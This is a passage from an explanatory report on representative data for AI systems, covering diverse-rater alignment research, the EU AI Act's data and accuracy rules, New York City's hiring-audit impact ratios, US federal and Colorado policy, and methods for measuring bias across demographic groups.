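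Personalisation avoids having to decide whose judgements count by giving each user the response that suits them. This seems right for the tone of a condolence message, but it is a poor way to answer a factual question. People may also prefer things that are bad for them or for others. Kirk and colleagues mention users who want a chatbot to seem human despite evidence that this can do harm.

In a third approach, the developer records how opinion divides, and the model either describes the main views or varies its answers in proportion to their support. On a question such as whether abortion is wrong, this treats the minority better than always giving the majority's answer. Other researchers propose voting rules from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. To help compare such methods, Community Alignment includes 2,582 requests that at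 least ten people have judged.

All of these methods depend on which responses the raters see. Developers usually produce the responses by running a model several times. When Zhang and colleagues generated four responses this way, in 60% to 80% of cases none reflected traditional values, or none reflected an emphasis on economic and physical security. Raters who would prefer such a response cannot choose it, so recruiting a more varied group of raters does not help.

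As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values". This raised the share of sets with at least one traditional response from 15% to 60%. They then trained models to favour particular values. Models trained on the usual responses, even those from 21 different models, did little better than the originals, but an automatic judge preferred models trained on the more varied responses in about 70% to 90% of comparisons.

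The same judge had labelled the training examples, and it agreed with human labels only 78% to 86% of the time, so the exact win rates are uncertain. The experiment also covered only two dimensions of values. A developer would still need raters who hold a view to judge whether a response expresses it well, because an answer that a model treats as traditional may not be one a traditional person would give.

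## Legal requirements for representative data and group-level results

A company that trains a general-purpose chatbot can largely choose its own raters. The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on representative data only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as hiring software, and its rules on tests and metrics for these systems are looser. New York City's Local Law 144, which also covers hiring software, prescribes a metric but sets no standard for training data. US federal policy since 2025 has opposed the kind of comparison between groups that the New York law requires.

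### Which systems the EU covers, and from when

Most of the Act's duties apply to the provider, the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market. The Act has two classes of high-risk system. One covers uses such as hiring, education, law enforcement, migration, access to essential services and the courts. The other covers products already subject to EU safety rules, such as medical devices, and their safety components.

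The duties for the first class were due to start on 2 August 2026. On 24 July the EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The law postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the first class and to 2 August 2028 for the second. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives late technical standards as one reason. A system already on the market when the duties start for its class is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly.

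### What Article 10 requires

According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, training, validation and test data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative", and as free of errors and as complete as possible for the system's purpose. The data must have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used, and must reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use. A provider that trained a skin classifier on clinic photographs would therefore have to consider whether those photographs suit an app that people use at home.

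Providers also have to examine the data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. They must identify gaps in the data and take steps against any biases they find. If a system involves no training, these rules apply only to its test data.

One clause requires providers to state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", which could help expose a poorly chosen prediction target. Under it, the developer of the American hospital algorithm would have had to write down that it used medical spending as a measure of medical need, and somebody might then have questioned that choice. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) treats underrepresentation as only one of several kinds of data bias.

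However, the article does not require equal results. *It's complicated* (2025), an analysis of how the Act relates to discrimination law, notes that the clause on correcting bias is aimed at an algorithm's inputs. A provider could balance its data carefully and still sell a system whose results differ widely between groups. The experiments on medical images showed that such gaps can remain even when the data is balanced.

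### What "sufficiently representative" leaves open

The Act does not specify whether the data should mirror the population or include enough people from each group to measure the system's performance on that group. Suppose a provider tests hiring software on 1,000 applicants who mirror the population, including 20 from a group that makes up 2% of it. If the software makes no errors on those 20, its true error rate for the group could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The Act's reference to statistical properties for groups suggests that 20 may be too few, but the Act sets no minimum.

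It is also unclear how far one dataset can make up for gaps in another. Article 10 allows providers to meet the requirements with a combination of datasets. This makes sense if a provider pools two training sets that cover different regions. But if the article also let a provider count older applicants in the training data towards a test set that had none, the test would not show how well the system worked for them.

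*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports the criticism that the word "sufficiently" weakens providers' obligation to deal with gaps in representation. Some qualifier was probably unavoidable, because no dataset can cover every combination of traits. But for most uses in the first class, providers assess their own compliance, so the company that would pay for more data also decides whether it has enough.

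Technical standards are supposed to make the duty more precise. A provider that follows a standard the EU has formally recognised is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing one standard on datasets and another on bias. Both were still in development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), although a related standard on quality management had been published.

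The draft on datasets defines metrics for representativeness, according to StandICT.eu's *Quality and governance of datasets in AI*. The draft on bias was published in November 2026. Its summary, in DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), covers bias from data and from design choices, and includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". If the final text relies on that specification, a company that never considered older applicants could overlook a failure that affects them.

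James Davenport, who convenes the working group for both standards, outlined an earlier draft in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (2025). The entry for measures of bias was marked "help welcomed". In October 2025, the standards bodies decided to save time by skipping the final vote on several delayed drafts if national members respond positively to a consultation. Comments from that consultation would wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The first edition could therefore leave known objections unresolved.

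Internet Policy Review's *Standardised bias?* questions whether standards bodies have the ability or the legitimacy to settle such matters. An engineering committee can reasonably specify how to calculate a confidence interval, but how high an error rate a minority should have to accept is a political question that the Act does not answer.

### Accuracy as a single figure

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" and providers to declare that level and the metrics in the instructions for use. The article does not mention groups, so a provider could meet this duty by declaring one average, such as the 3.8% error rate in the opening example, which hid a tenfold gap.

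Article 13 partly makes up for this by requiring the instructions to include the system's performance for specific groups "when appropriate" (European Commission, *Article 13*), but it does not specify when that is. The instructions go to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A job applicant has no right under this article to see them.

The choice of test data also affects the declared figure. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) points out that the accuracy score and its margin of error depend on a sample that resembles real use. If the sample leaves out a group, the provider can report a wrong score with a narrow margin of error.

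Article 9 requires testing before a system goes on the market, against metrics and thresholds that the provider has set in advance. It does not list test scenarios, whereas vehicle rules specify some manoeuvres and dummies. A law that covers both exam marking and medical devices could hardly include such a list, so the choice of scenarios also depends on the standards.

### New York City's impact ratio

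Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to employers in New York City that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote. They must commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary of it, and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The audit compares results by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*.

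The required metric is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. The following table gives figures for a hypothetical employer with 2,000 applicants.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Asian | 200 | 56 | 28% | 0.93 |
| Black | 450 | 117 | 26% | 0.87 |
| Hispanic | 320 | 80 | 25% | 0.83 |
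| Native American | 30 | 3 | 10% | 0.33 |

Auditors often flag a ratio below 0.80, a rule of thumb from federal employment guidelines, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss differences among the highest scorers. If an employer interviews only the top 5%, two groups with equal shares above the median may still have very different chances of an interview.

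The impact ratio does not measure accuracy, so a tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1.00 for every large group. But an auditor can calculate the ratio without knowing how well the rejected applicants would have done the job.

### How a small group drops out

The city's rules let the auditor leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The 30 Native American applicants in the table make up 1.5%. Without them, the lowest published ratio is 0.83, so the employer appears to be above the usual 0.80 threshold. But if the tool selected Native American applicants at the same 30% rate as white applicants, it would pick three or fewer of the 30 less than 1% of the time.

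The summary must still give the excluded group's number of applicants, its selection rate and the auditor's reason for excluding it. A careful reader could divide 10% by 30% and get 0.33, but somebody who looks only at the ratios would see no problem.

It is reasonable to exclude some small groups, because one extra hire in a group of ten changes its selection rate by ten points. But a minimum number of people would be a better cutoff than a minimum share of applicants. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, a group that makes up 1.9% has 1,900 members, which is plenty. In an audit of 200, a group that makes up 3% has only six members, and the auditor has to include it.

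Combining sex and ethnicity makes exclusion more likely. If an ethnic group makes up 3% of applicants and half of its members are women, the men and the women each make up 1.5%, so the auditor can leave out both. The audit could then miss a problem that mainly affects the women, such as the one the face analysis audits found.

The required audit does not cover age or disability. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list demographic inclusiveness and data reliability among the problems they met when building software for these audits. Auditors also have considerable discretion. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), they may leave out certain historical data, such as particular periods, if they disclose the choice.

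### Few published audits and weak enforcement

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. This does not prove that the other employers broke the law, which applies only if a tool replaces or substantially assists a human decision. Employers largely judge for themselves whether their tools do this, so someone who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law.

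Impact ratios were above 0.8 in nearly all the published audits that Wright and colleagues found. The tools may produce results that are that similar across groups, but employers with bad results have more reason to decide that the law does not apply to them. The published audits are therefore poor evidence about hiring software in general.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies, according to AI Audits USA. The department had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, according to a newsletter from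 the Comptroller that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reproduced.

Fines are $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and they can accumulate daily, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). For a large employer that expects an embarrassing ratio, the risk of a fine may seem preferable to publication. The city has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (DCI carries out many of these audits itself, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement.)

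### The federal government's opposing policy

In US law, a practice has a disparate impact if it disadvantages a group, even if nobody intended it to. The impact ratio is a standard way to look for this. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, to eliminate liability for disparate impact as far as possible. It directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules that impose this liability.

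According to the order, employers who fear being sued over unequal outcomes will balance their hiring by race. That would mean treating individuals differently because of their race, which civil rights law is supposed to prevent. On this view, unequal selection rates may simply reflect differences in qualifications, and the law should punish only deliberate discrimination.

Defenders of disparate-impact law reply that it does not require equal outcomes, since a 1971 Supreme Court ruling lets an employer defend a practice by showing that the job requires it. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so a president can't repeal it by executive order, and applicants can still sue. A test of intent would also miss most of the failures in AI systems. For example, nobody appears to have meant the hospital algorithm to favour white patients.

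The order's argument is somewhat persuasive against comparing selection rates, because an employer could raise a poor ratio by choosing people according to race. The 1991 law forbids employers to adjust test scores by race. The argument is much less persuasive against comparing error rates, because a company that finds its skin classifier missing cancers on dark skin can collect more images of dark skin without harming people with light skin.

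A second order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (23 July 2025), requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts answers. Its examples include an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. That was a failure, since a picture of a historical person should resemble that person. But it came from what the model was made to output, and developers can broaden the data or the tests without requiring similar outputs.

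Critics reply that neutrality has no agreed definition and that an order singling out one set of ideas is itself not neutral. The worry that models lean one way has some support, since all 21 models in the survey of raters leaned towards secular values in English. But the survey could show this only because it included people with many different values. An agency that wants a neutral model would need a similarly varied group of people to judge it.

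Neither order forbids developers from collecting representative data or reporting results by group, but both remove some of the pressure to do so, because federal agencies are less likely to ask for either.

### Colorado's law in December 2026

Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that a third executive order, in December 2025, sought to limit state AI laws and named Colorado's. According to the order, a ban on "algorithmic discrimination" could force models to give false results to avoid different outcomes for different groups. This can happen where groups actually differ in the outcome a model predicts. In the hospital case, however, the change that selected more Black patients also made the model better at finding illness.

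Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and users to assess their systems every year. The law never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, the US Justice Department joined the suit on its side, and a federal magistrate judge blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026, as McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked* describes.

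On 14 May Colorado's governor signed SB 26-189, which replaces the state's AI Act and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law drops the duty of care and the annual assessments but retains duties to disclose information and keep records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. A rejected applicant may learn that a tool influenced the decision, but the law does not require the company to check whether the tool works worse for the applicant's group.

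Enforcement may also start late. According to LawFuel, the court's stay covers the new law too. It lasts until 14 days after the judge rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI does not have to file that request until the state finishes writing its detailed rules.

### Measuring groups without knowing who is in them

Calculating an error rate or an impact ratio for a group requires knowing who belongs to it. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) examines the conflict this creates in Europe, where the AI Act requires providers to look for bias but data protection law generally prohibits using data on ethnicity, health, religion or sexual orientation. The prohibition does not cover age or sex, so a provider can compare men and women under the ordinary rules, but it needs special permission to compare disabled and non-disabled people.

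The original AI Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to check for bias. The Digital Omnibus moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to all other AI systems and models. Article 4a took effect with the Omnibus in July 2026, more than a year before the duty to examine data for bias. A hospital or an employer can now use sensitive data to check a system it has bought, but ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act* states that the extension creates no obligation to do so.

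An organisation may use sensitive data only if this is "strictly necessary" and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job. It must limit access, record why it needed the data, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Europe's data protection authorities had asked for the permission to stay narrow, according to the National Law Review. Davenport explained in 2025 that the standards committee was not working on this clause, partly because it did not know how to standardise terms such as "strictly necessary". A cautious company may decide that it is safest not to check for bias.

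Organisations have three main ways round the problem, and each adds an error of its own.

**Voluntary reporting.** An employer can ask applicants to state their ethnicity or disability, but the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose a tool selects 20% of a group's 500 applicants and 25% of everyone else. If 300 members of the group state their ethnicity and the tool selects 72 of them, the measured rate is 24%, and the impact ratio appears to be 0.96 instead of 0.80. New York's rules require the summary to give the number of people whose group is unknown, so readers can at least see how large this error might be.

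**Inferred traits.** An auditor can estimate ethnicity from a person's surname and address, or skin tone from a photograph. Random mistakes in these estimates make the gap between groups' results look smaller, especially for a small group. Suppose a group makes up 500 of 10,000 applicants, and the method correctly identifies 80% of its members but also wrongly assigns 5% of everyone else to it. The estimated group then has 400 real members and 475 other people. If the true selection rates are 10% for the group and 30% for everyone else, the measured rates are about 21% and 30%, so the impact ratio appears to be 0.70 when it is really 0.33. But if the method works better for poorer members of a group than for richer ones, the gap can look larger than it is.

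Inference does not avoid the legal problem either. A guess about someone's ethnicity can still count as sensitive data in the EU, and New York City's guidance does not allow inferred data in its audits.

**Testing by a third party.** An outside body can test the system on volunteers who agree to state their traits, so the company never has to record its own users' ethnicity. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested police face search this way, and the proposed police law would make independent testing compulsory. However, the volunteers and test conditions may differ from those in real use, as the laboratory's sharp photographs differed from CCTV pictures. The method suits face recognition better than hiring, because the tester knows the right answer for each face, while testing a hiring system would take a large set of realistic applications.

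An outside auditor could instead analyse the company's real records, which would avoid the problem with volunteers. But organisations that rely on Article 4a to use sensitive data may not give other parties access to it. An independent auditor may therefore have to bring its own data, or write the test and let the company run it.
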